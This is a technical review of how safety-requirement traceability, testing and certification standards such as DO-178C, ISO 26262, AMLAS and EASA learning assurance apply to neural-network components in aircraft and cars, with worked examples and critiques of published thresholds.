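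Salay and Czarnecki therefore propose that engineers check, before development starts, whether they can specify a safety requirement completely. If they can, they must program it. "Detect obstacles within 10 meters" passes this check because radar or lidar can meet it with conventional signal processing. This requirement would suit a slow shuttle that can safely stop for anything. A car that braked hard for every drifting plastic bag would create a new hazard, so its engineers may still need the network.

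Some learned components have a complete requirement. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer describe a small network from the avionics maker Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The network replaces an algorithm that needs more computing power, and that algorithm could presumably supply the right answer for any test. Even with those answers, the engineers would not know which weights implement which part of the algorithm.

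### From the requirement to a weight

Engineers don't write low-level requirements for the individual weights of a neural network. Aravantinos and Diehl (2018), in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks*, argue that this gap comes from the kind of task engineers give to networks. If engineers could divide pedestrian detection into smaller tasks, each with its own requirement, they could program those tasks. They train a network instead because decades of attempts to divide and program the task gave worse results.

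The ground-spoiler logic, `armed and (gear or wheels)`, is small enough to show what gets lost. A single artificial neuron can compute the same thing. It counts each true input as 1 and each false input as 0, multiplies each by a weight, and compares the total with a threshold:

`extend := (a*armed + b*gear + c*wheels >= t);`

With weights of 2, 1 and 1 and a threshold of 3, the neuron matches the written logic for every input. With weights of 1, 1 and 1 and a threshold of 2, it extends the spoilers when any two inputs are true. During a take-off run the gear carries load and the wheels turn, so the spoilers would rise even if the pilot had not armed them.

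In the written version, a reviewer can point to the words `armed and` as the implementation of "only when armed". No single number in the neuron implements the requirement, because it holds only if *b* + *c* is less than *t*. An engineer can work out this condition for one neuron, but in a large network the corresponding conditions may involve millions of weights.

Researchers can sometimes describe what a part of a trained network responds to. AVSI's *Final Report AFE 87* (2020), written by engineers from aircraft makers, suppliers, NASA and the FAA, gives the example of a network whose first layer detects edges while later layers detect eyes, noses and mouths. Researchers identify these features only after training. No requirement called for them, and nobody can show that the list is complete. AVSI concludes that tracing a network back to its requirements may be impossible.

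### What coverage and tests still show

Both versions of the neuron run the same line of code, which contains one decision with a single condition. Two tests, one where the condition is true and one where it is false, are enough for full MC/DC. The version with the dangerous weights passes both, and it also passes all four original MC/DC tests for the spoiler code, because none of those tests combines unarmed spoilers with loaded gear and turning wheels. If those four cases were the training set, both sets of weights would fit it perfectly.

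Full-size networks are just as easy to cover. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an experiment in which one randomly chosen input reached 100 per cent of a network's code. Each image runs practically the whole network program, so engineers cannot find a gap by looking for unexecuted lines. Cofer (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, adds that code coverage cannot reveal insufficient training data.

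Researchers have proposed coverage measures for neural networks, such as the share of neurons that the tests activate. These at least distinguish one set of images from another. However, an engineer can look for the requirement behind an unexecuted line of code but not behind an inactive neuron, because no requirement specifies when the neuron should be active.

Requirements-based testing is less affected, because engineers can still link a test image to the requirement it exercises and run the network on it. But ISO 26262 treats every failed software test as serious, at every ASIL, because programmers can remove any error they know about. Suppose the network misses the pedestrian in 50 of 10,000 test images. If the engineers retrain it on those 50, they no longer have an independent test set, and if they don't retrain it, they have to argue that the miss rate is low enough. Salay and Czarnecki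 note that the standard accepts a very low error rate for hardware but not for software.

They also estimated how much of the standard's verification and testing would remain usable. They judged whether each method would still work, counted highly recommended methods twice and recommended ones once, and averaged the results over the four ASILs. Here "verification" means methods such as inspection and code analysis:

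| Component | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the model | 50% | 52% |
| Specification, but people cannot interpret the model | 26% | 97% |

A pedestrian detector usually has neither a complete specification nor a model that people can interpret. Salay and Czarnecki give no score for that case, but the score cannot exceed the lower figure in each column, 26 per cent for verification and 52 per cent for testing. These figures count methods and don't measure how much each contributes to safety. They also apply only where the network is one component in a designed architecture. Salay and Czarnecki excluded systems that learn the whole path from sensors to steering. Such systems lack the boundaries to which engineers attach component requirements.

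### Finding behaviour that nobody required

The forgotten maintenance routine in the spoiler software was a separate piece of code, so an assessor could find it by looking for its requirement. Unwanted behaviour in a network may not be confined to a separate part of it. Suppose most pedestrians in the training images were on zebra crossings. The network may learn to depend partly on the stripes and miss people who cross elsewhere. The weights that produce this error also help to detect pedestrians correctly, and a reviewer could not find the error by reading them.

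Tests will also miss it if the test images come from the same streets. Salay and Czarnecki therefore want engineers to establish why each test passed or failed, and they count a pass for the wrong reason as unintended function. A heat map of the pixels that most influenced an output might reveal the stripes. Some explanation tools learn to imitate how a person would justify the answer. Salay and Czarnecki reject these explanations as evidence because they may not match what the network computed.

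AVSI compares pruning, a common step, to removing dead code. Engineers prune a network by deleting the weights that contribute least to its outputs, and they can often delete more than 90 per cent with little loss of performance. Pruning is riskier than removing dead code, because dead code does nothing for any input, whereas a deleted weight had little effect on the examples the engineers used but might have mattered for a rare one. Pruning also doesn't make the remaining weights easier to trace.

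The FAA's Overarching Properties initiative handles unrequired behaviour differently. An applicant would have to show that the stated behaviour is what users need, that the implementation is correct, and that anything in it beyond the stated behaviour has no unacceptable effect on safety. This last property, called innocuity, does not require engineers to trace every weight to a requirement. Paul, Prince and colleagues have developed an approach for machine learning based on these properties, but AVSI warns that the properties are no easier to establish for a network than the claims they would replace. To show innocuity for the pedestrian detector, engineers would still have to discover that it depends on stripes or show that the rest of the car makes the error harmless.

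### The effect of retraining

When programmers change written software, they use the trace links to work out which requirements and tests the change affects. Suppose engineers discover the take-off fault in the neuron with weights of 1, 1 and 1 and a threshold of 2. They add the missing case to the training data and retrain the neuron, which might produce weights of 3, 2 and 2 and a threshold of 5. This fixes the fault and changes the neuron's output for only one of the eight possible inputs. But all four numbers are different, so comparing them with the old ones does not show directly which behaviour has changed.

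The same happens on a larger scale in the pedestrian detector. At each step, the training program measures the network's error on a batch of images and adjusts the weights that contributed to it. A few hundred new pictures of wheelchair users can therefore alter every weight and might make the network worse at detecting children. Engineers can keep some layers fixed, but every image still passes through the layers that changed.

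AVSI listed as an open question how much retraining is needed after a change to the sensors or the network's structure. It also recommended that developers disable learning in service and have any retrained version recertified before deployment.

As long as the retrained detector meets its contract, the rest of the car needs no new verification. The detector has no similar boundary inside it, so the earlier test results apply only to the earlier weights, and the supplier has to repeat the full set of tests.

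### Treating weights as configuration data

Part of a learned component is still traceable. The program that runs a trained network is ordinary code, mostly loops that multiply and add. Engineers can trace each operation to a description of the network and verify the program under DO-178C. With fixed weights and fixed arithmetic, the same input gives the same output. AVSI questions whether developers can rely on this when they don't fully understand the network's internal states, but repeatability doesn't depend on understanding them. Koopman and Wagner's warning about unrepeatable tests concerns randomised algorithms, such as route planners that generate candidate paths at random.

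A network can still change between the training computer and the aircraft's computer, for example because the two round numbers differently. Bezzecchi and colleagues say that engineers cannot tell whether this has happened by checking software or hardware items separately, and have to compare the installed model with the trained one after integration.

The last option is to treat the weights as a parameter data item, DO-178C's category for files that alter a program's behaviour without altering its code, such as configuration tables. Developers can put a file of weights under configuration control like any other file, but the standard also requires them to verify all the behaviour that results from its contents. This takes eight tests for the spoiler neuron, whereas a black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible versions. Dmitriev and colleagues reject this approach because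 they consider such verification impossible for large networks.

Training alone does not cause the difficulty. AVSI describes engineers who use machine learning to tune the feedback settings of a flight-control system, then fix the settings and check stability with the methods they would use for hand-tuned values. This works because there are few settings and control theory explains their combined effect. Collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and 300 internal neurons fall between that case and a pedestrian detector. AVSI cites proofs of selected safety properties for these networks. The proofs provide less than the standard demands for parameter data, but far more than a review of the weights could.

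Dmitriev and colleagues suggest another way to fit a network into the existing rules. They move training to the system level and give the finished model to the software team as its low-level requirements. Code then traces to the model, as it does when engineers generate code from a control diagram, but the trace breaks between the high-level requirements and the model. They show that a frozen network can meet every applicable objective at Level D, which has no objectives for low-level requirements. At Level C, developers would also have to show that the model is accurate, consistent and traceable, and reviewers cannot confirm this by reading it.

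The Level D route has had some practical success. The FAA approved a means of compliance for the Collins altitude adviser, a Level D function whose recommendations the pilot can ignore. Classifying the weights as configuration data or low-level requirements makes the paperwork tidier, but the evidence that they produce the right behaviour still comes from tests. Tests may be sufficient where a failure does little harm, but they do not justify the same treatment for a network that controls the brakes.

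### Tracing the development record instead

Aravantinos and Diehl accept that engineers cannot trace individual weights, so they propose tracing the material that produced them. The training data, the network's architecture and a "learning configuration" replace low-level requirements. The configuration includes the error measure, the random seeds and the versions of the software and hardware that ran the training. Together, these items should determine the weights uniquely. The handwritten inference code traces to the architecture, and the weights trace to the exact version of the data set.

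The link from the requirement to the data needs more detail. If the requirement is to recognise obstacles in towns, every image in the set matches it, so linking each image directly to the requirement is uninformative. Aravantinos and Diehl insert a domain coverage model that divides the domain into parts, such as one-way streets and roundabouts. Engineers link each image to a part, and each part to the requirement. A part with no images is a gap in the data. If thousands of images fall into one part, the division is probably too coarse, though Aravantinos and Diehl don't specify a limit.

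Aravantinos and Diehl also want developers to record the trial and error that leads to an architecture. Developers would link each version to its predecessor and to a score that shows an improvement. A single score can hide a loss, though. If a new version finds 100 more adults but misses 20 more children, the total improves while the car becomes more dangerous to children. Aravantinos and Diehl acknowledge that developers could also present their final version as their first attempt. They suggest limiting how much a network may change at each step, but admit that this may be too restrictive.

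The proposal was a sketch without an experiment, and the safety conference SAFECOMP rejected it in 2019. One reviewer objected that the domain coverage model gives no confidence that the trained network will meet its high-level requirements. The objection is correct. A conventional trace link doesn't prove correctness either, but it lets a reviewer compare a requirement with the code that implements it. A link from a requirement to 5,000 pictures of roundabouts lets the reviewer judge the pictures, but not what the network learned from them. The trace record is still valuable after an accident, when investigators need to know which data produced the installed weights. EASA's guidance now calls for a similar record, from data collection to the final model.

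### What the standards bodies took up

Aviation's standards bodies reached much the same conclusion. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), which EUROCAE issued as ER-022, compared existing aerospace standards with the way developers build learned systems. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the concerns it listed included the traceability of models defined by data, the sufficiency of that data, unintended behaviour and explainability. It also raised the problem of connecting components that have error rates to conventional systems that assume deterministic behaviour.

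The same two bodies then began drafting ED-324/ARP6983, a standard with its own development process for data and models. The draft treats the code that runs the finished network as ordinary software under DO-178C, but not the weights, for which developers must provide evidence about data, training and performance. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee limited the planned first release to Levels C and D because it had not agreed on guidance for A and B.

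Koopman and Wagner suggested avoiding much of the problem by assigning all the safety requirements to a conventionally written monitor that shuts down the learned component when it behaves unsafely. AVSI later recommended similar architectures. The monitor can have a complete trace, but it protects the car only if the monitor's designers can define unsafe behaviour and the car has a safe way to stop.

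The table gives the state of each link for a network with frozen weights and labelled training data.

| Link | Status | What might replace or supplement it |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard to system requirement | Survives | No replacement needed |
| System requirement to component requirement | Survives in part; the data settle what the text leaves open | Testable limits on behaviour, with requirements on the data |
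| Component requirement to low-level requirement | Breaks | Links to the data, architecture and learning configuration |
| Network description to inference code | Survives | No replacement needed, but engineers must compare the installed model with the trained one |
| Weight back to requirement | Breaks, except for small sets of parameters | A record of how training produced the weights; evidence that unrequired behaviour is harmless |
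| Requirement to test | Survives, but some tests will fail | A justified limit on the error rate, measured on independent data |
| Test to code, through structural coverage | Easy to complete, but uninformative | Coverage of the operating conditions |
| Change to affected behaviour | Breaks inside the component | Full re-verification against the component's contract |

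## Writing requirements a learned component can be tested against

Engineers cannot trace a requirement to the weights of a network, so they test the component as a whole, and the quality of the requirement limits the quality of the tests. Ready-made networks often come without a requirement. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) discusses a car that uses YOLO, a common object detector, and LaneNet, a lane detector, to follow its lane and the vehicle ahead. Neither network has a specification of how large its errors can be, so anyone who builds them into a car has to work out which errors the car can tolerate.

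### What a tester needs to know

*A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) begins with a requirement, written in a standard industrial style, that the lane detector shall pass the positions it has detected to the lane tracker when lane markings are visible.

Nobody could test a detector against this requirement, because it doesn't specify whether a worn marking in heavy rain counts as visible, how far a reported position may be from the paint, or how often the detector may miss a marking. A detector that never finds anything meets the requirement as written, because it has no positions to pass on.

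The University of York case study proposes a template with more parts. In the example below, the numbers for the threshold, inputs and failure probability come from the study, and the rest is invented.

| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| Context: the part of the operational design domain (ODD) that the requirement covers | A US highway in dry daylight |
| Condition | Both lane markings are present |
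| Metric | Error in the car's estimated sideways position |
| Threshold | 0.66 m |
| Number of inputs | The error may exceed the threshold for at most 143 consecutive frames |
| Failure probability | 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour |
| Confidence | 95 per cent |

The number of inputs matters because one bad frame barely changes a car's path, whereas a long run of them can steer it out of its lane. The failure probability is harder to use because confirming it directly would take more than 600 million hours of driving without a failure. Engineers therefore have to translate it into limits they can check on a set of images.

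### The York lane-centring case

The car in the study is 1.8 m wide and travels at a constant 31 m/s (112 km/h) in a lane 3.7 m wide, which leaves 0.95 m on each side when it is centred. A network finds the lane markings in each camera image, a tracker uses them to estimate the car's offset from the lane centre, and a controller steers. The requirements run down four levels:

| Level | Requirement |
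|---|---|
| System | The car stays within the safe drivable area, with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour |
| Perception | The position error exceeds 0.66 m for no more than 143 consecutive frames, with a failure probability of 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour; the tracker extrapolates from old detections for no more than 0.94 s |
| Learned component | Limits on position errors, false detections, missed markings and runs of frames without a detection |
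| Network | Accuracy of at least 0.889, recall above 0.910, precision above 0.995, and a mean squared error below "0.66 m" |

Accuracy is the share of all results that are correct. Recall is the share of real markings that the network finds, and precision is the share of reported markings that are real. The study equates 0.94 s with 94 frames, so the camera evidently takes 100 frames a second. The car therefore travels 44 m during the 143 frames.

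Shahbeigi and colleagues record every link between these levels in a table, with a reference to the paragraph that justifies it, so an auditor who looked only for missing links would find none.

### Recomputing the thresholds

Shahbeigi and colleagues base the accuracy requirement on two kinds of failure. Some inputs make the network fail every time, and developers have to eliminate those failures before release. Other failures tend to persist because successive frames look alike. For these, they assume an initial error probability *p* that grows by a factor of 1.05 per frame. They require the cumulative probability over 143 frames to stay below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, and conclude that *p* must be below 0.027.

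That figure comes out if one multiplies the growing probabilities of all 143 frames:

*p* × 1.05*p* × 1.05²*p* × … × 1.05¹⁴²*p* = 1.05¹⁰¹⁵³ *p*¹⁴³ = 6 × 10⁻¹⁰

Under another natural reading, the error probability itself must still be below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ at the last frame, which would limit *p* to about 6 × 10⁻¹³. So the study appears to have used the product. But the later factors in the product are not probabilities, because they grow from 0.027 to above 1 at the 76th frame and about 28 at the 143rd. If they are capped at 1, the same equation allows *p* to be as high as 0.24.

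The mistake happens to make the limit stricter, but the limit also depends heavily on the growth factor, which the study assumes rather than measures. The product formula gives 0.86 with no growth and 0.001 with a growth factor of 1.10.

The units don't match either. The limit of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ applies to one stretch of 143 frames, while perception's budget is set per hour. An hour contains about 2,500 such stretches, so the limit would permit a failure probability of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, more than 300 times the budget.

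An error probability of 0.027 corresponds to an accuracy of 0.973, but the study sets the requirement at 0.889, which allows about four times as many errors. It cites protective features elsewhere in the design and the results of offline validation, but gives no calculation. Those features might justify the lower figure, but then they need their own requirements in the trace. Which errors the lower figure tolerates is also unclear. According to the study, any reproducible failure found in validation invalidates the earlier assumptions, and a frozen network repeats every error when given the same image, so every error found in validation is reproducible.

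The recall and precision thresholds depend on a second limit. The component must not go 94 consecutive frames without a detection, from which Shahbeigi and colleagues derive a maximum probability of 0.798 that it detects nothing in a given frame. This is the 94th root of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, so they treat frames as independent, although they have just assumed that errors persist. Their growth formula would have given 0.083.

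They derive thresholds of 0.910 for recall and 0.995 for precision from 0.027 and 0.798, but meeting these thresholds is neither necessary nor sufficient for meeting the two limits. In 1,000 frames, a detector could find 202 markings, miss 27, report no false ones and correctly report nothing in the other 771. It would meet both limits with a recall of only 0.88. If almost every frame contains a marking, as on a well-kept highway, a detector with a recall of 0.910 can fail in 9 per cent of frames, more than three times the derived limit. The accuracy requirement is redundant, because any detector that meets the other two thresholds has an accuracy above 0.905.

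The last requirement compares a mean squared error, which has units of square metres, with a length of 0.66 m. If the intended limit is 0.66 m², a detector that is always 0.8 m out passes with 0.64 m², even though its error exceeds 0.66 m in every frame. Taking the square root would fix the units, but an average still doesn't limit the largest error or how many frames in a row can have large errors. Suppose a detector is exact in 9,800 test frames and 2 m out in 200 consecutive ones. Its root-mean-square error is only 0.28 m, but if the tracker passes the error on, the car has a wrong position for two seconds, longer than the 1.43 seconds the perception requirement allows. Testers would learn more by running the detector and tracker on continuous video and recording the longest run of frames with an error above 0.66 m.

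The trace in this study is complete, but meeting the lower requirements doesn't establish that the ones above them are met. Shahbeigi and colleagues leave the full derivations to a later paper, which may justify some thresholds better. Until then, an assessor would have no reason to accept 0.889 over 0.95 or 0.8.

In *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025) surveyed earlier methods and found few concrete solutions for traceability. They favour attaching to each link a satisfaction argument that explains why meeting the lower requirement is enough to meet the higher one. The lane-centring study does attach justifications, so reviewers evidently have to check the arithmetic as well.

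### A derivation that can be checked

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) derives a numerical requirement for a learned component in an aviation example. A camera on a taxiing aircraft feeds a network that looks for No Entry signs, and the system warns the pilots when they approach one. The pilots remain the main safeguard, so the safety assessment classes a malfunction of the warning as minor and allows a rate of 10⁻³ per flight hour. Dividing that rate among the system's parts and allowing for two signs per flight leaves the learned component a maximum probability of 2 × 10⁻⁴ of missing a sign during a taxi operation.

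Pai assigns the learned component both an assurance level and this failure probability, whereas DO-178C assigns software only an assurance level. A frozen network always gives the same output for the same image, but the images it gets wrong occur with some frequency in service, and engineers can treat that frequency as a failure probability in a fault tree.

At the maximum taxiing speed of 30 knots, the aircraft covers 46 m during the pilot's three-second reaction time and another 20 m while braking. The system has to start detecting the sign at 85 m, which leaves about 1.2 seconds. The network examines twelve images in that window, and the system confirms a sign if at least six of them contain a detection. It therefore fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more. If each image has the same probability *p* of a miss, independently of the others, the probability of failure is the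 sum of

C(12, *i*) *pⁱ* (1 − *p*)¹²⁻ⁱ

for *i* from 7 to 12, where C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images from twelve. At *p* = 0.1 the sum is 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the permitted value. It reaches 2 × 10⁻⁴ at *p* = 0.124. Pai accordingly requires the network to miss the sign in no more than 10 per cent of images, which means a recall of at least 0.9 in testing.

Pai states the independence assumption openly, but it is a strong one because twelve images taken within about a second share the same glare and dirt on the sign. Suppose the network misses one sign in a thousand in all twelve images, and otherwise misses 9.9 per cent of images at random. Its average miss rate is just under 10 per cent, so it passes, yet the system fails for at least one sign in a thousand, five times the permitted rate. Pai also keeps the original requirement on the whole component, a detection probability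 of at least 0.9998 per sign. Tests on complete approaches to a sign would check that requirement without assuming independence, though they would need many more recordings.

### Requirements within the AMLAS process

Researchers at York had earlier developed AMLAS, a process for building a safety case for a learned component. The name stands for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, illustrate its six stages with a car that has to recognise stop signs:

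| Stage | Work | Stop-sign example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Define the component's role, surroundings and safety requirements, whatever technology it uses | Detect signs in 95 per cent of frames within 80 m; report false signs in under 1 per cent of frames; place signs within 1.2 m |
| 2. Requirements | Translate these into performance and robustness requirements on the network | Mean average precision of at least 0.90, including in rain, fog and glare |
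| 3. Data | Specify, collect and check the data | Remove German signs that do not occur on UK roads |
| 4. Learning | Train candidate networks, choose one and log the decisions | Weigh missed signs against false ones |
| 5. Verification | Test the network on data that its developers have not used, with formal proofs where feasible | Find how much fog makes the network fail its requirement |
| 6. Deployment | Test the network on the final hardware and monitor it in service | Repeat the tests after compressing the weights |

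Each stage has a template for part of the safety argument, which developers complete with their own claims and evidence. They may need to return to an earlier stage when they find a problem. If the fog tests fail, for example, they may have to revise the robustness requirements and collect more images.

The second stage replaces three requirements that a driver would understand with a single score, average precision, which is the network's precision averaged over all levels of recall. A detection counts as correct if its box overlaps the true box enough. A network that finds 90 per cent of the signs with no false alarms, and never finds the rest, scores 0.90. It meets the new requirement but fails the original requirement to find 95 per cent.

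Box overlap is also a poor measure of distance. If the car estimates distance from the size of the box, a box 6 per cent too small places a sign at 85 m when it is at 80 m. The predicted and true boxes still overlap by 89 per cent, well above the 50 per cent threshold used in many benchmarks, but the distance error is four times the permitted 1.2 m.

Paterson and colleagues recognise that developers must show the score satisfies all three original requirements. They suggest expert review, or simulating a system that contains a component with the permitted performance. Simulation is the better check if the engineers give the simulated car the worst errors the requirement permits, since reviewers could easily overlook the two cases above. Paterson and colleagues also list the choice of precise metrics as an open question. In *The missing link* (2021), Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues had identified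 the same weakness in safety cases for automated driving, which state safety requirements for the vehicle and performance requirements for the component without an argument connecting them. They proposed a template for that argument.

### The gap between intent and specification

Salay and Czarnecki found that a complete definition of a pedestrian was missing, and even a sound derivation can't supply one. Safety engineers use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend a system to do and what they manage to specify.

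*Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) points out that robustness to small changes in an image has a precise mathematical definition. But a network can meet that definition and still be consistently wrong. Engineers want perception to detect everything that affects a driving decision and nothing else. They have no comparable formula for that, so they rely on the training data instead.

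The labels in the data depend on people's judgement, which varies. Shahbeigi and Hawkins cite an experiment in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and agreed with their own earlier labels only 81 per cent of the time on average. Labels for road scenes may well be more consistent, but even small errors can make a good detector fail a strict threshold. If labellers overlook 1 per cent of the lane markings in a test set, a perfect detector will have a measured precision of 0.99 and fail the York requirement of 0.995.

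Their survey describes several ways to narrow the gap. Salay and Czarnecki have proposed partial specifications, which record what engineers know about a concept without fully defining it. For example, a wireframe of jointed body parts can describe many pedestrians, though not all. Engineers can therefore use it to check some of the network's answers, but not as the full requirement. Other researchers use human perception as the standard. If a driver can still recognise an object after a change to the image, the network should recognise it too. This gives testers a threshold, provided that they measure what drivers can see.

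Errors also vary in their consequences. Missing a pedestrian on the pavement may do no harm, while missing one in the car's path can be fatal, yet recall counts both equally. A detector that misses 5 per cent of pedestrians, all of them far from the road, could be safer than one that misses 1 per cent, all of them directly ahead. *Checklist to Transparently Define Test Oracles for TP, FP, and FN Objects* (2023) observes that engineers typically don't know which false or missed detections lead to failures of the vehicle. Shahbeigi and Hawkins warn that high recall does not by itself make a network safe. The lane-centring study notes that a false marking close to the car is more dangerous than a distant one, but its accuracy and precision thresholds give both the same weight.

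### Tracing the conditions of use to the network

A failure rate also depends on the test conditions. The York template therefore ties each requirement to part of the ODD. Engineers start with one set of conditions, such as a sunny highway, then add rain and other variations until the parts together cover everything that affects the network. They can leave out an attribute such as air temperature if it has no effect, but they record that decision so a reviewer can question it.

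In aviation, EASA expects developers to define the learned component's own operating conditions and trace them to those of the whole system. It calls the system's conditions the "operational domain" and the component's the "operational design domain". Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, found no guidance on how to define and trace these conditions. Their framework, developed at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), starts from a description of how people will use the system. Engineers tabulate the system's operating conditions and identify which functions a network will perform. They then decide which conditions are relevant to each network and convert them into quantities that the network receives as input.

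They applied the framework to a collision-avoidance system that tells pilots to climb, descend or turn. Such systems look up their advice in tables too large for some aircraft computers, and neural networks can compress the tables. One network handles vertical manoeuvres and another handles horizontal ones. For the vertical network, the conversion includes these steps:

| System's conditions | Network's conditions | Reason |
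|---|---|---|
| Altitude from 10,000 to 66,000 ft | Height difference from −10,000 to 10,000 ft | The advice depends on the relative height of the two aircraft |
| Any latitude and longitude | Omitted | The advice does not depend on location |
| Positions from GPS | GPS error of zero | Assumed because GPS is usually accurate |
| A pilot carries out the advice | Reaction time of zero | Assumed, as in earlier research |

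An engineer can check the first row. Each aircraft may climb or descend at up to 5,000 ft per minute, and the network's time horizon is at most 60 seconds, so two aircraft can close a vertical gap of at most 10,000 ft in that time.

The last row is traceable but unrealistic. If a pilot takes five seconds to respond, an aircraft descending at 5,000 ft per minute loses more than 400 ft before the pilot acts. Testers who draw all their cases from the network's stated conditions will never try a late response, but the table at least makes the assumption visible. Werner and colleagues compare their table for the horizontal network with an earlier definition of the same domain, which had only six parameters. The earlier version didn't specify the type of aircraft, so developers could have included helicopter data without breaking any stated condition.

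Werner and colleagues' format also has a column for how often each value occurs, but they left it blank for nine of the vertical network's sixteen attributes, to be filled in once developers have collected the data. Until then, a requirement on the failure rate is incomplete. Suppose a network gives wrong advice in 1 per cent of encounters in level flight and 20 per cent of those in steep climbs. Its overall error rate is 1.2 per cent if 1 per cent of encounters involve a steep climb, and 10.5 per cent if half of them do. The format cannot express conditions that depend on one another, such as flight rules that restrict the permitted altitudes, or conditions that change over time. Werner and colleagues judged that they had fully met eight of the eleven EASA requirements they considered and partly met the other three.

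### Applying the method to an existing driving system

*Safety of Perception System for Automated Driving* (2022) starts from a finished product, version 7.0 of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. The researchers limited the conditions of use to a 3.4 km stretch of the A270, a Dutch highway. They analysed the hazards there, set safety goals for the vehicle, and used fault trees to derive goals for the parts of the perception system. They then wrote separate requirements for conventional software and for machine learning from these goals, and looked for a feature in Apollo's design that would meet each one.

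The researchers found such features for 38 of the 58 requirements. Apollo's design met all the requirements on conventional software, so the 20 failures all concerned machine learning. A pass meant only that the design included a suitable feature. The researchers did not measure how often the networks make errors on the A270, so the running system's failure rate is unknown even for the requirements that passed.

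## Using evidence about data and training in place of a trace to code

Engineers need grounds for believing that a trained network meets its requirements. For written software, many of those grounds come from the trace to code. For learned components, regulators propose learning assurance, which is planned evidence about the data, the training and the trained model. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote EASA's definition, under which developers must show that they have found and corrected the errors in the learning process, and that the component meets its requirements "at a specified level of performance". They must also show that the component generalises sufficiently, meaning that it performs well on inputs outside the training data, and that it is robust, meaning that it performs well when noise or other disturbances affect the inputs.

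### The W-shaped process

*CoDANN II* (2021), by EASA and the Swiss aircraft-vision company Daedalean, presents a 2020 diagram that joins two Vs into a W. The W has two low points because developers build the component twice. At the first, they train a model, usually on powerful computers on the ground. After verifying this model, they implement it at the second low point as the inference model that runs on the aircraft. On the last upward stroke, they verify the inference model, integrate it and check the component against its requirements.

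| Step | Work | What developers record |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Decide how to meet each learning assurance objective | A plan, including the links to conventional development |
| Requirements | Define the component's behaviour, ODD and data | Each requirement, and the link from the component's ODD to the system's operating conditions |
| Data management | Collect, label, divide and check the data | The origin of the data, every later change, and the results of the checks |
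| Training | Choose an architecture and train it | The architecture, settings, data version and training environment |
| Verification of the trained model | Measure performance, generalisation and robustness | The measures used and the results on independent data |
| Implementation | Convert the model for the aircraft's computer | Each conversion, and evidence that it did not degrade the model |
| Verification on the target | Test the installed component | Results against the requirements, and a comparison with the trained model |

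Developers usually go through the W more than once. If a trained model fails in fog, they may need more fog images, a different architecture or a narrower ODD.

### Requirements on the data

EASA's concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024) calls for data quality requirements alongside the requirements on the component. The data requirements specify how people label the data, how accurate the data must be, and how developers will trace them from their origin and protect them from corruption.

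The data also have to be complete and representative. A complete data set contains every condition in the ODD, and a representative one contains them in roughly the proportions that occur in service. These aims can conflict. If it snows on 1 per cent of flights, a representative set of 10,000 images has about 100 with snow, which may be too few to train or test a network. Developers can add more snow images, but then they have to reweight the test results to estimate the error rate in service.

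Developers divide the data into a training set for adjusting the weights, a validation set for choosing between versions, and a test set for measuring the chosen version. A careless division makes the test meaningless. Suppose a camera takes twelve images during each approach to a sign. If the developers shuffle all the images first, the test set will contain near copies of the training images, and a network that has memorised the training images will score well. Keeping all the images from an approach in the same set avoids this, and doing the same for each airport makes the test harder. EASA expects strict independence at higher assurance levels but may accept some shared data where a failure would do little harm.

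In *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues wrote data requirements for a system that finds and reads airport signs in camera images. The data had to include three American airports, four kinds of weather, four times of day, and three ranges each for distance, camera height and sideways offset. They tagged the images, and their software linked the tags to the requirements and charted how well the data covered each one.

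A chart of this kind can look complete even when the data cover few combinations of values. Each image has one value for each of the six attributes, so four well-chosen images could cover all twenty values. But the values form 1,296 combinations, and four images would leave 1,292 of them untested.

The requirements may also be wrong. The four times of day are morning, afternoon, dusk and dawn, so images taken at night aren't required. The greatest distance is 16 m, which an aircraft taxiing at 30 knots covers in about a second. In Pai's example, braking from that speed takes 20 m. One proposed use of the sign classifier is to brake automatically when an aircraft crosses a holding position without clearance, and a component that met every data requirement could still recognise the sign too late. These gaps are acceptable in a demonstration, but in a real project EASA would expect experts on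 the system and on the component to review the ODD, and they ought to notice both.

Data verification then compares the collected data with the requirements. Reviewers can't recheck millions of labels by hand, so they check a random sample. If they find no mistakes in 300 labels, they can be 95 per cent confident that no more than about 1 per cent of all the labels are wrong. Lowering that limit to 0.1 per cent requires a sample of about 3,000 labels, again with no mistakes.

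### Training and generalisation

Developers have to identify the hardware and software they used for training. If they want to argue that the training process reliably produces safe models, they also have to qualify those tools, which means showing that the tools can be trusted for that purpose. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA prefers that applicants rely on the training environment as little as possible and concentrate on the finished model.

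EASA also asks for a quantified bound on how well the model generalises, which developers can calculate from a test set. If a pedestrian detector misses the pedestrian in 50 of 10,000 independent test images, its miss rate under the same conditions is below about 0.63 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. This holds for a network of any size, provided the developers did not use those images to train or choose it.

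Another method starts from the training data and the complexity of the network. If the weights take up *k* bits, training has selected one of 2ᵏ possible networks. A standard result in learning theory says that, with 95 per cent confidence, the true error rate exceeds the error rate on *n* independent training examples by at most

√((*k* ln 2 + ln 20) / (2*n*))

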